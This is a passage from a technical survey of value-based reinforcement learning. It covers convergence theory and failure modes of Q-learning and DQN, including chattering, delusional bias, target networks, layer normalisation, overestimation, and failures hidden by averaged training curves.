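In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (2022), later retitled *Does DQN Learn?*, Gopalan and Thoppe developed a general way to analyse such behaviour. They began with an experiment on a task with two states and two actions, using a DQN with a linear function in place of the neural network. The agent still used two standard methods to stabilise learning: it trained on stored past transitions and computed targets from a delayed copy of its parameters. One of its two features was the optimal action-value function,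 so the parameters (1, 0) would have represented that function exactly.

Three runs started from the same parameters, which gave the agent an optimal initial policy except for occasional random actions. One run converged to the optimal values. Another converged to a worse policy. In the third, the greedy policy kept switching between two policies that were both worse than the initial one. More data would not have improved the two failed runs, because they had already reached their long-run behaviour.

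The explanation starts by dividing the parameter space into greedy regions. All parameter settings in a region rank the actions the same way, so they give the same greedy policy. This fixes the sampling distribution within the region, and the average update has the form b − Aw, with a different A and b for each region. If A is positive definite, the updates pull the parameters towards the point where Aw = b, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark.

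The learner can converge to a landmark that lies inside its own region. If the landmark lies outside that region, the parameters eventually cross a boundary, the greedy policy changes, and the parameters start moving toward a different landmark. In the experiment, the optimal policy and one inferior policy both had their landmarks inside their own regions, and random variation in the data determined which one a run reached.

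The updates on both sides of a boundary can also push the parameters back towards it. The parameters then move along the boundary until the two pushes cancel, which Gopalan and Thoppe call a sliding mode. Young and Sutton's oscillation task is an example. Suppose the agent makes small, shrinking updates after each episode instead of refitting its values completely, and always chooses the higher estimate. When B looks better, it goes left, which pulls the estimates for B and C towards 0 and 1 respectively. When C looks better, it goes right, which pulls them towards 3 and 2. Both estimates converge to 1.5, and the agent goes right half the time, so its average return is 1 when 2 is possible.

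The estimates in this example converge, but the policy never does. Researchers call this rapid switching near a boundary chattering. Policy oscillation is the broader term, and also covers agents whose values swing widely as the policy changes, as they do when the agent refits completely after every switch. (Deep networks show a related effect called policy churn, which a later section describes.)

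Geoffrey Gordon observed chattering in 1996 in Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next. He later proved that Sarsa's parameters stay within a bounded region, but the proof gives little information about the policies in that region. In a 1999 list of open problems, Sutton wrote that a chattering solution "can be completely satisfactory in practice" and asked what theory could guarantee about its quality. Switching does little harm if the policies on both sides of the boundary are good, but the oscillation task shows that one of them can be the worst policy available.

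Gopalan and Thoppe proved that if A is positive definite in every region, the parameters stay bounded and approach a set that these combined dynamics allow, such as a landmark or a sliding mode. Sarsa meets this condition under mild assumptions, but Q-learning may not. Their proof covers a simplified learner that draws its states from the current policy's long-run distribution and uses no stored data or delayed copy. They also constructed a discounted task in which every run of this learner ends at the same landmark, where the greedy policy is the worst of the four possible policies.

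### Targets that assume an impossible policy

Q-learning has a further problem when its value function can express only some policies. Its target takes the action with the highest estimated value for each next state separately. But states share parameters, so there may be no parameter setting that makes all those actions greedy at once. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, call the resulting error delusional bias.

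Their example has four states in a row, no discounting and two actions, "advance" and "stop". Advancing from the fourth state earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping in the first state earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent directly to the fourth state; otherwise the episode ends. Stopping in any other state also ends the episode. No other action earns anything. The best policy advances in every state and earns 2.

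The agent cannot express this policy with these features. The value of advancing is 0.8w₁ in the first two states and −w₁ in the last two. The value of stopping is always 0 in the second and third states. The agent therefore advances from the second state only if w₁ is positive, and from the third only if w₁ is negative. The best policy it can express stops in the first state and advances from the fourth, for an average return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

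Q-learning with a random action on half of all steps does not find this policy. It converges to w₁ = −0.235, and its values for stopping in the first and fourth states settle at 0.279. The estimate for advancing from the third state is 0.235. This becomes the target for advancing from the second state, where the estimate is −0.188, so the update pushes w₁ up. But raising w₁ lowers the estimates for advancing from the third state, which supplied the target, and from the fourth. The updates settle on a compromise in which the estimate for advancing from the fourth state is 0.235 instead of 2. That is less than the 0.279 for stopping, so the agent stops there too and earns 0.3.

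Lu and colleagues showed that Q-learning converges to the best policy the agent can express if it leaves out updates that assume an impossible combination. In their example of what they call the discounting paradox, an agent trained with γ = 1 learns a worse policy than one trained with γ = 0, even when both are judged by undiscounted return. A shorter horizon can help because it passes fewer inconsistent values backwards.

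This bias remains even when the agent has unlimited data, unlike the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. Lu and colleagues argue that it can affect any function class of limited capacity, including a neural network of fixed size. The bias also overlaps with the problem in Young and Sutton's tasks. In both, an update that suits one policy changes the values the agent uses to choose another.

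### An exploration rule that keeps Q-learning bounded

Researchers had known for decades that Q-learning with linear function approximation could diverge, but they had no general way to prevent this without changing the algorithm. Meyn (2023) proved in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* that a suitable exploration rule is enough to keep the parameters bounded.

Under this rule, the agent takes a random action on a small share of steps. On all other steps it chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

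exp(κQ(s, a)/‖w‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the parameter list and κ is a large constant. (The division by ‖w‖ applies only when ‖w‖ is at least 1.) Under an ordinary rule of this type, without the division, doubling all the parameters makes the agent greedier. Under Meyn's rule it changes nothing, because Q(s, a) and ‖w‖ both double.

The proof relies on the agent staying close to greedy, so that the action it takes next is nearly always the one with the highest estimate, which Q-learning uses in its target. Learning is then almost on-policy, and an argument like the one for on-policy TD shows that large parameters shrink on average. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead describes the rule as a way to keep the policy from becoming too greedy as the parameters grow. That explains the division by ‖w‖, but Meyn's theorem also requires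 a large κ, so the policy must still be nearly greedy.

The theorem allows very little random exploration. The share of random actions must be below

(1−γ)² / ((1−γ)² + γ²)

which is about 1.2% for γ = 0.9 and 0.01% for γ = 0.99, or one action in roughly 10,000. This condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. In Meyn's simulations of Baird's counterexample, an agent that acted at random half the time converged for γ = 0.95 and diverged for γ = 0.99. With less random exploration, it converged for γ = 0.99 as well.

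Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate. They bounded the average squared length of the parameter list by a term that shrinks to zero as learning continues, plus a constant. The shrinking term depends on the starting parameters, and the constant depends on the discount factor, the rewards, the features and the numbers of states and actions. For Q-learning with a table, they proved a similar bound on the distance from the optimal values, in which both terms shrink to zero.

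### What a bounded set leaves open

The remaining constant bounds the size of the parameters but does not measure error. A region of that size may contain good and bad policies, several fixed points, or a cycle that the parameters follow forever. Meyn's theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists, but it does not establish whether there are others or whether the learner will reach any of them.

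Mehta and Meyn (2026) showed in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* that several fixed points can exist even with ideal features. Their example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, and the agent tries to minimise costs rather than maximise rewards. One of the two features is the optimal action-value function, so the weights w = (1, 0) give the correct values. The other is the optimal action-value function for a different set of costs. Under Meyn's exploration rule, with 0.1% random actions, there is also a fixed point at about w = (0.01, 0.99).

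Mehta and Meyn ran the learner 500 times from a starting point between the two fixed points, and about half the runs approached each one. The optimal policy always takes action 1. The policy at the wrong fixed point differs only in state 0, where it takes action 0. Solving the Bellman equation for both policies gives the wrong one a discounted cost of 6.56 from state 0 and 3.68 from state 1, compared with 2.92 and 1.92 for the optimal policy.

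The wrong fixed point persists for the same reason as the bad policies in the five-state tasks. The two sets of costs match for the actions that the inferior policy takes, so the estimates for those actions are almost exactly right. The estimate for action 1 in state 0 is badly wrong, with a total cost of about 8.6. The action's immediate cost is actually only 1.03, but the agent takes it too rarely for the data to correct the estimate.

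Completely random exploration removes the wrong fixed point in this example, and every run then converges to the right values. The same kind of exploration can cause divergence on Baird's counterexample. So an engineer may have to choose between exploration that keeps the parameters bounded and exploration that would reveal a better action. Mehta and Meyn say no theory explains why random exploration works so well in their example.

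A learner with only one parameter provably converges to some fixed point, though different runs may reach different ones. With two parameters, existing theory doesn't rule out a permanent cycle, and with more parameters the behaviour can be even more complicated.

### Conditions that lead to a good policy

Tabular Q-learning finds an optimal policy under the conditions given earlier. Convergence results also exist for tasks whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. The same strong assumption made a linear class Bellman complete, and it rules out the kind of sharing that caused the problems in the examples above. In other cases, most theorems guarantee either convergence or a good policy, but not both.

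One way to get convergence is to make the policy change slowly as the parameters change. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2026), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, a corrected version of a 2008 conference paper, proved that Sarsa with linear functions converges with probability 1 if the agent keeps exploring and the sensitivity of its policy to the parameters is below some limit. If w* is a fixed point, the average update pulls the parameters w towards it at a rate of at least c − λ. The constant c comes from the on-policy stability argument and is proportional to 1 − γ, while λ measures how much the changing policy can disturb the update and is proportional to the sensitivity. Sarsa therefore converges when λ is smaller than c.

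The limit on sensitivity tightens as the effective horizon grows, and a nearly greedy policy usually exceeds it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about the quality of the final policy. In Young and Sutton's worst-policy task, B looks better than C whatever the agent does, at least with Monte Carlo evaluation. Any smooth rule that favours the higher estimate therefore goes right less than half the time, and earns less than an agent that tosses a coin. Melo and colleagues also give a condition under which Q-learning converges, but it severely restricts the behaviour policy. The correction changed this condition, so anyone relying on the 2008 version should check which condition they are using.

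If the value errors are small in every state, the policy's loss is limited too. When an agent repeatedly evaluates its policy with an error of at most ε in any state and then switches to the greedy policy, its eventual loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ)². The bound for fitted value iteration has the same multiplier, which is so large when γ is close to 1 that the errors must be tiny for the bound to be useful. The agent may still oscillate, but eventually only among policies within this loss. Young and Sutton point out that practical algorithms rarely provide a limit on the largest error. In their tasks, the error is zero in every state that the current policy visits and as high as 3 elsewhere.

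Updating all the actions in a state equally often can also help. Even with a table and no bootstrapping, an agent that switches to the greedy policy after every episode can get stuck. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) reports that this can happen when the agent updates the currently greedy actions much less often than the others. It also proves that the agent reaches the optimal values if it updates only the first state and action of each episode and chooses that action uniformly at random. Earlier proofs for general tasks also required every state to be equally common, which is much harder to arrange. The new proof applies only to tables, so it doesn't cover the errors caused by shared parameters.

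Another method, from Lu and colleagues, changes what the agent learns. It stores several possible values for each action, along with the parameter settings that would let the agent follow the policy each value assumes. It discards combinations of values that no setting allows, and provably finds the best policy the agent can express. It runs in polynomial time for linear functions, but it keeps a separate entry for every state and action, so it does not scale directly to large tasks.

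Weaver and Baxter trained their function on the difference in value between the two states that could come next. This targets the ranking directly, and they proved that in their two-state system it never makes the policy worse. Monte Carlo policy-gradient methods use no value estimates and adjust the policy in the direction that increases its average return. The best policy the agent can express is always a fixed point of these methods, so, unlike the learner in the worst-policy task, they do not move away from it on average. They can still stop at a local optimum, and their updates are noisy.

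Mehta and Meyn suggest a simpler precaution: train several times, measure the return of each resulting policy, and keep the best one. In their example, the chance that ten runs from the starting point they used would all miss the optimal policy is about one in a thousand. The precaution fails when every run ends with the same policy, as in the worst-policy task. Measuring the return there would reveal that the policy is poor only to someone who knew that a better one existed.

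## What do the stabilising methods for neural networks guarantee?

The failures in the previous sections involved linear functions and very small networks. Large applications use deep neural networks, and engineers adopted most of the methods that stabilise them because the methods worked in experiments. The theory followed years later and mostly covers simpler learners than the ones engineers train.

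### How a deep Q-network learns

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013, learned to play Atari video games from screen images. It is Q-learning with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs one estimated value for each action. Its standard form, from 2015, also has a replay buffer, which stores past transitions, and a target network, which is a delayed copy of the main network. Training repeats six steps:

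1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, or occasionally a random one.
2. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in the replay buffer, which drops its oldest entry when full.
3. It draws a small batch of transitions at random from the buffer.
4. For each transition it computes the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q⁻(s′, a′), where Q⁻ is the target network.
5. It adjusts the main network by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target.
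6. After a fixed number of steps, it copies the main network's parameters into the target network.

For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) used a buffer of a million transitions, updated the network on a batch of 32 after every fourth action, and copied the parameters after every 2,500 actions. Each transition was used in about eight updates on average, and there were 625 updates between copies.

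Random batches from the replay buffer make successive updates less alike than learning only from the agent's latest steps would. But the buffer holds data from older policies, which makes learning more off-policy. Replay also cannot stop the two-state chain from diverging. If the buffer contains the two states in equal numbers, the average update is the same as before.

The table shows what replay and the other common methods guarantee.

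| Method | What it does | Bounded? | Convergent? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | reuses old transitions | no | no | no |
| Target network | delays changes in the target | if repeated fitting is stable | if repeated fitting is stable | for tables |
| Target network with projections and a penalty | also limits the parameters | yes | for linear functions | within a loose bound, for one fixed policy |
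| Layer normalisation with a penalty | rescales the hidden layer | assumed | for wide networks and one fixed policy | no |
| Double estimators | choose and evaluate actions separately | no | no | less overestimation |
| Pessimistic critics | use the lowest of several estimates | no | no | less overestimation, but often underestimation |

### What a target network can repair

While the target network stays fixed, the main network's updates do not change its targets, so training it is an ordinary regression problem. If the main network nearly solves that problem before its weights are next copied to the target network, the training between copies amounts to one round of fitted value iteration. Learning is then stable only if repeated rounds of fitting shrink the errors.

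Target networks do not prevent divergence on the two-state chain with equal updates at both states, because each complete fit multiplies w by 1.188. With α = 0.1 and a copy after every 1,000 updates, w doubles in about 4,000 updates, compared with 15 without a target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues also note that a target network only slows the divergence in this example.

Copying the parameters to the target network less often can stabilise learning on Baird's counterexample. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) reports experiments on it with a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The parameters diverged with a copy after every 1, 5 or 10 updates, and converged with 500 or more updates between copies. This example differs from the two-state chain because each of Baird's seven states has a parameter of its own, so the function can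 fit any seven targets exactly. A complete fit therefore shrinks the largest error, as a sweep through a table does.

Fellows and colleagues also proved a result that covers off-policy data and nonlinear functions. It assumes that repeated complete fitting shrinks the errors around a fixed point, that the regression problem is well behaved, and that training stays in the region where both conditions hold. A small enough constant step size and a long enough period between target-network updates then bring the parameters close to the fixed point on average. As in the tabular case, the parameters keep fluctuating around it as long as the step size is constant.

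If the step size shrinks to zero while the period stays the same, the target network no longer helps. The parameters barely move between copies, so a whole period has the same effect as one slightly larger ordinary update.

Fellows and colleagues argue that a penalty on the distance between the main and target parameters can always make repeated fitting stable without moving the fixed point. The two-state chain is a counterexample. A penalty of strength η changes the growth factor from 2.97/2.5 = 1.188 to (2.97 + η)/(2.5 + η), which is above 1 for every positive η. Their full penalty has another term, but on this chain no setting of it makes the fitting stable while keeping the regression itself stable.

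### Where the proofs for target networks converge

Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, gave early convergence proofs for several kinds of target network, for linear functions that evaluate one policy. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, extended such proofs to off-policy evaluation and Q-learning. Their target network doesn't wait for a periodic copy. After every update it moves a small fraction of the way towards the main parameters, which engineers call a soft update. The proof has four main requirements:

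- The value function is linear, and no feature is redundant.
- Both step sizes shrink, but the target network's shrinks faster, so the main parameters eventually face an almost fixed target.
- Two projections pull the parameters back whenever they leave a large ball.
- A penalty of strength η on the squared size of the main parameters is large enough relative to the features.

Both sets of parameters then converge with probability 1 to the solution of (A + ηI)w = b, the regularised fixed point from the earlier discussion of penalties. In Q-learning, A and b also depend on the policy at that solution.

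For evaluating a single policy, Zhang and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of the best achievable error plus a term proportional to η. That term includes the rarest state-action pair's share of the data raised to the power −2.5, a factor of 100,000 when the share is 1%. The theorem for Q-learning guarantees convergence but does not bound the error, so it does not show that the learned values or the greedy policy are good.

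The theorem can also require a larger penalty than stability does. On the two-state chain with equal updates, repeated fitting becomes stable once η exceeds 0.47, but the theorem requires about 2.45. With a reward r for leaving state 1, the larger penalty gives w = 0.25r, close to the best achievable 0.2r. The larger penalty happens to help here because the best w is small.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Baird's counterexample, the learners with a target network converged even without the penalty or the projections, while ordinary off-policy learners diverged even with a mild penalty. Zhang and colleagues left open when a learner can do without the penalty, but the two-state chain shows that it sometimes can't. *Regularized Q-Learning* proves that a suitable penalty alone makes linear Q-learning converge.

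*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) analyses plain target updates with a constant step size and no penalty or projection. In Q-learning the greedy policy can change from round to round, so each round of fitting may multiply the error by a different matrix. Lee's main condition is that products of these matrices shrink to zero whatever the order of the policies. If this holds and the step size is in a suitable range, the learner converges to the exact projected fixed point with any sufficiently long copying period or any sufficiently slow soft update. The two-state chain fails the condition because its only matrix is the number 1.188, which is greater than 1.

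Lee's main proof covers average updates, and random samples need additional noise analysis. The result also leaves the accuracy of the fixed point open.

When values are stored in a table, the limit is the true optimal value function, so target networks can guarantee accuracy as well as convergence. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) works out how often a table-based learner should copy its values. A rough fit is enough to improve the estimates early on, but each fit has to be more precise as the remaining error shrinks. The best period between copies therefore grows by a factor of about γ^(−2/3) with each copy, so at γ = 0.99 it doubles about every 100 copies. A constant period needs more samples by a logarithmic factor.

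Weissmann and colleagues also ran experiments on a small grid and, using a DQN, on a lunar-landing task. With short periods, training sometimes failed completely. With medium periods, it progressed quickly and then stalled, and with long periods it was slow but succeeded. Lengthening the period during training made learning steadier, although the theorem does not cover the DQN.

### Two sources of instability in a network

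A neural network can be unstable even with on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built an example in 1997 in which TD learning with a nonlinear function diverges even though the agent samples from the policy it evaluates.

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) separated this problem from the off-policy one. They examined the Jacobian of the average update, the matrix describing how the update changes with the parameters. For a linear function, the Jacobian is −A. Learning is stable if the Jacobian J is negative definite, meaning that uᵀJu is negative for every direction u in parameter space.

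Write x for a state-action pair and x′ for the next one. Let g(x) be the rate at which the estimate for x changes as the parameters move in direction u, and let c(x) be the rate at which g(x) itself changes. Then uᵀJu is the sum of two parts:

Off-policy part: γE[g(x′)g(x)] − E[g(x)²]

Nonlinear part: E[(TD error at x) × c(x)]

The off-policy part measures how much more an update raises the target than the estimate. On-policy sampling makes this part negative, by the same argument as for linear TD, as long as the estimates respond to the direction u at all. Off-policy sampling can make it positive, because the estimates may respond much more strongly at the next pairs than at the pairs in the data.

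The nonlinear part is zero for a linear function, which has no curvature. In a network, it can be positive under any sampling distribution. If the TD error and c(x) are both positive, a small move in direction u makes the estimate more sensitive to further moves in that direction, so the next update moves further the same way.

### The layer-normalisation theorem

Layer normalisation rescales the outputs of a hidden layer separately for each input, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Gallici and colleagues' version also divides by the square root of the number of units, so that the vector of outputs has a length of at most 1. For example, it turns the outputs 1, 2, 3 and 6 into −0.53, −0.27, 0 and 0.80. The result would be the same if all four original outputs were 100 times larger.

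Normalisation limits the effect that destabilises the two-state chain, where the feature is twice as large in the next state. For a direction u of length 1 that changes only the final layer's weights, |g(x)| and |g(x′)| are at most 1 whatever the data, provided the network applies no further nonlinearity after the normalisation. The off-policy part is then at most the average of γ|g(x)| − g(x)², which peaks at γ²/4 when |g(x)| = γ/2, or 0.245 for γ = 0.99. Normalisation therefore limits the instability but does not quite remove it, and the penalty on squared parameters described earlier (an ℓ2 penalty) can cancel the rest. The off-policy contribution from the weights in earlier layers and the nonlinear part both shrink towards zero as the hidden layer gets wider.

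Gallici and colleagues turned this into a convergence theorem with the following assumptions:

- The parameters stay in a compact, convex set, which means a closed and bounded region without dents or holes.
- The step sizes meet the same two sum conditions as in the theorem for tables.
- The activation functions are smooth, and the data come from a fixed distribution, either as independent samples or from one well-mixing chain.
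- The hidden layer has more than some finite number of units.
- The final layer has a penalty slightly stronger than the limit just derived, and the earlier weights have a small one.

The expected squared distance between the parameters and a TD fixed point then goes to zero. The learner needs neither a target network nor a replay buffer, and it may use off-policy data.

The theorem assumes that the parameters stay bounded, on the grounds that a projection can always keep them in the region. Gallici and colleagues regard this projection as a formality that stable learners do not need in practice. The theorem also does not give the required network width. Its convergence result covers evaluating a fixed policy, but a Q-learner's greedy policy and data both change as it learns.

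Gallici and colleagues remark, citing Kolter, that reaching a TD fixed point does not imply a value error of zero. The penalty can make the error very large. Suppose one state always leads back to itself with a reward of 1, so that its true value is 100 for γ = 0.99. With the normalised network and the weakest final-layer penalty that the theorem allows, the estimate V settles where

1 − 0.01V − 0.245V = 0

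This gives V = 3.9. Without the penalty, the learner would have converged to 100, because the data here are on-policy. Gallici and colleagues warn that a large penalty pulls fixed points towards zero, and recommend it only where normalisation alone fails.

In a test on Baird's counterexample, layer normalisation together with the penalty made learning stable. Most of the effect came from normalisation. A small penalty was enough when combined with it, and the penalty alone made little difference. This confirms the stabilising effect, but the test could not have revealed the bias in the one-state example, because all the true values in Baird's problem are zero and the penalty pulls the estimates towards the right answer.

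Normalisation without the penalty was enough in all the other experiments. The learner, PQN, collects data from many copies of a game at once, and it reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games without a target network or a large buffer. These runs are good evidence that the method works, but the theorem does not cover them.

Earlier proofs for neural TD relied on more artificial conditions. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that TD with a sufficiently wide network reaches the global minimum of the projected Bellman error. As with linear functions, the value error at that minimum can be large. *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) points out that earlier proofs assumed either an infinitely wide network or a projection step, and that practitioners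 use neither.

### Soft divergence in Atari games

Before most of these proofs existed, van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often deep Q-learning becomes unstable in practice. They trained 336 variants of DQN three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each. The variants combined four bootstrapped targets, four network sizes, returns of 1, 3 or 10 steps before bootstrapping, and seven ways of sampling transitions from the buffer. Some of these sampling methods favoured transitions with large TD errors, which moves the sampling distribution further from the policy's own.

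Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. Van Hasselt and colleagues called a run "soft divergent" if an estimate exceeded that limit. This happened in 61% of runs with the ordinary Q-learning target, and in 33% with a target that reduced overestimation but still bootstrapped from the main network. Targets that took their values from a separate target network were the most stable, and the version that also reduced overestimation had a rate of about 10%.

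| Change, with the ordinary Q-learning target | Share of runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| from 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% to 21% |
| from small to larger networks | 53% to 67% |
| from uniform sampling to strong preference for large TD errors | 52% to 77% |

The results in the first and third rows fit the theory of the deadly triad. The result in the second row surprised van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected larger networks to behave more like lookup tables.

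The value estimates did not grow without limit in any run. They often rose above a million early in training and then usually fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern on the two-state chain by adding one learnable number u to both features, so that the values became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The estimates grew and then converged to zero.

Variants with soft divergence tended to score worse, but the relation was loose. Some variants with value estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because their errors roughly preserved the ranking of the actions. The best-scoring variant used the ordinary Q-learning target with 10-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling.

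Soft divergence covers only value estimates that are impossibly high. Realistic values in these games are usually far below 100, so an estimate of 90 can be badly wrong without counting as soft divergence. The correlation between high estimates and low scores also doesn't establish that the high estimates caused the poor play.

### Overestimation from the maximum

The maximum in the Q-learning target turns noise into overestimation, as the two-action example for tables showed. The bias grows with the number of actions. With ten actions that are all worth 0, and independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54. If new errors of this size entered every target, the accumulated bias B would satisfy

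B = γ(1.54 + B)

For γ = 0.99 this gives B = 152, about a hundred times the bias of a single update, but this is an extreme case. In a table, small enough steps average the noise away, and a clear gap between the best action and the rest reduces the bias. A network's errors can last much longer, because each new fit may introduce new errors. The bias can change the policy because the noise and the number of good actions usually vary between states.

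Unbiased errors can also lead to bad choices. If one of two actions is better by 0.1 and their estimates have the same independent errors as before, the agent picks the worse action 47% of the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that such mistakes also change the data the agent collects next.

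They describe another source of overestimation, which they call a self-reinforcing trap. In a typical DQN, the actions share most of the network but have separate outputs. A reward for taking action a in state s therefore raises the estimate for a in similar states, often including the next state s′. The maximum at s′ may then select a again, which raises the target for a in s. If the agent replays one such transition repeatedly, the estimate can approach r/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 followed by no further reward could end up with an estimated value of almost 100. That estimate is wrong even though it is bounded and convergent, and it would not count as soft divergence.

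As evidence, Chen and colleagues report that when they trained an agent on the Atari game *Alien*, the highest-valued action in the next state often matched the action just taken. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a good player often repeats an action for several frames.

### Double estimators and pessimistic critics

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to select the action for the target and the other to supply that action's value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action overestimated in the first set is not systematically overestimated in the second, so the upward bias disappears.

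Double DQN uses the main network to select the action and the target network to evaluate it. The target network is a delayed copy of the main one, so their errors are similar. In the ten-action example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would leave half the bias, or 0.77 per update. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) instead trains two action-value functions that bootstrap from each other. Across 57 Atari games, its method overestimated less than Double DQN and scored better in aggregate.

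Independent estimators can instead underestimate the maximum. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, again with unit Gaussian errors. The first estimator picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the second estimator's value for the chosen action averages 0.76, when the correct answer is 1. The ordinary maximum would average 1.20.

Other methods use low value estimates by design. TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. Maxmin DQN uses the lowest estimate from several networks. The table shows the bias when every action is worth 0 and all errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.

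| How the learner forms the target | Bias per update | Accumulated bias at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| highest of ten actions, one estimator | +1.54 | +152 |
| one estimator picks from ten actions, a second evaluates | 0 | 0 |
| one estimator picks from ten actions, the lower of the two evaluates | −0.05 | −5 |
| lower of two critics, action chosen without regard to their errors | −0.56 | −56 |
| lowest of ten critics, action chosen without regard to their errors | −1.54 | −152 |

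The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on how strongly the choice of action favours positive errors. Taking the minimum of two critics nearly cancels the bias in the third row, but it underestimates heavily when the agent chooses its actions in some other way. Engineers often accept underestimates for actions absent from the data, where overestimates are especially dangerous.

Neither double estimators nor pessimistic critics guarantee that value estimates stay bounded or converge. The two-state chain has only one action, so double estimators have no maximum to correct. On the same chain, two critics that start with the same positive w and train on the same data stay identical and both diverge.

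Underestimates can also last longer than overestimates. An agent that overvalues an action tends to try it and collect data that lower the estimate, but a greedy agent avoids an action it undervalues, as the corridor robot did when it kept going left.

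## How do learners fail while their training curves look normal?

A training curve usually plots the average return of several runs against the amount of training. The average can hide bad runs and brief collapses, and the return depends only on situations the agent meets. An agent may also get worse after the experimenter stops recording. Researchers often conclude that a learner has converged when its curve rises and levels off, so they can miss these failures. Bootstrapping contributes to some of them, but others occur without it.

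### Smooth averages of unstable runs

*For SALE* (2023) compares a typical published curve with the record of a single run. The learner is TD3, the method described earlier that uses the lower of two critics' estimates, and it controls simulated robots. Each of the ten runs lasted 5 million steps, with a ten-episode evaluation every 5,000 steps. Each point on a standard curve averages ten successive evaluations from all ten runs, or 1,000 episodes. These curves look smooth even though the individual runs do not. In the last million steps, an evaluation had about a 30% chance of being followed, within the next ten evaluations, by one at least 50% worse.

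Averaging can hide frequent collapses in performance. Suppose each run scores 100 on nine out of ten evaluations and 0 on the other, with the failures at random times. An average of 100 evaluations then stays near 90, with a standard deviation of only 3, so the curve looks like that of a learner that always scores about 90.

As one remedy, *For SALE* keeps a copy of the best policy so far. A new policy replaces the copy only if its worst result over 20 episodes beats the stored policy's worst result. With a newer algorithm, TD7, this raised the average score after 5 million steps from 6,519 to 7,397 on the walking robot Walker2d, but made no clear difference on the running robot HalfCheetah. Keeping a copy protects the policy that the engineer will use, but does not make learning any steadier.

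Other algorithms can be steadier. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic method that learns from its current policy's data and limits how far each update can change that policy. They used tuned settings, trained PPO 30 times on each of seven control tasks, and estimated the return of the successive policies from 500 starting states. Their measure of degradation is

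(best return so far − current return) / (best return so far − average return so far)

Degradation is the drop from the best return to the current return, divided by the gap between the best return and the average. If the best return is 100, the average 60 and the current return 80, degradation is 0.5. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on Walker2d.

The latest policy was nevertheless usually good. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided each run into three phases, which gave 21 combinations of task and phase. In 20 of them, the median run's latest policy was at least 75% of the way from the worst return to the best. This is good evidence that a typical run of a well-tuned learner ends with a good policy. But the median of 30 runs would look the same if a few had failed completely.

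### Rare runs that fail completely

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, found such failures in DQN, the deep Q-network, on nearly every small task they tried. On PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, about 5% of runs ended with very low returns, so there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten runs include none of them. In their example, all ten runs went well, and four of the confidence intervals they computed for the average return lay entirely above the true average, which they estimated from 250 runs.

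The failures on other tasks were just as severe. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away and collected huge penalties until a time limit ended the episode. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

Some common ways of reporting results hide these agents. The interquartile mean discards the best and worst quarters of the runs, so if one run in five fails and the others score about the same, the reported figure hardly changes. Short time limits have a similar effect. In Mountain Car, an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, so one that never gets there loses 200 points under a 200-step limit and 10,000 under a 10,000-step limit. Patterson and colleagues showed that shorter limits made another neural-network learner look better and more consistent on this task.

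Even a precisely measured average return may not match the return of any actual agent. In 1,000 runs of DQN on Mountain Car, the average final return was about −425, but the most common result was about −450, and a smaller group of agents reached about −250.

These results show that the failures happen, but not why. An agent stuck in a corner may have learned wrong values from good data, or it may never have reached the goal while exploring. In the second case, its values could be accurate for everything it has tried.

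### A steady score from a changing policy

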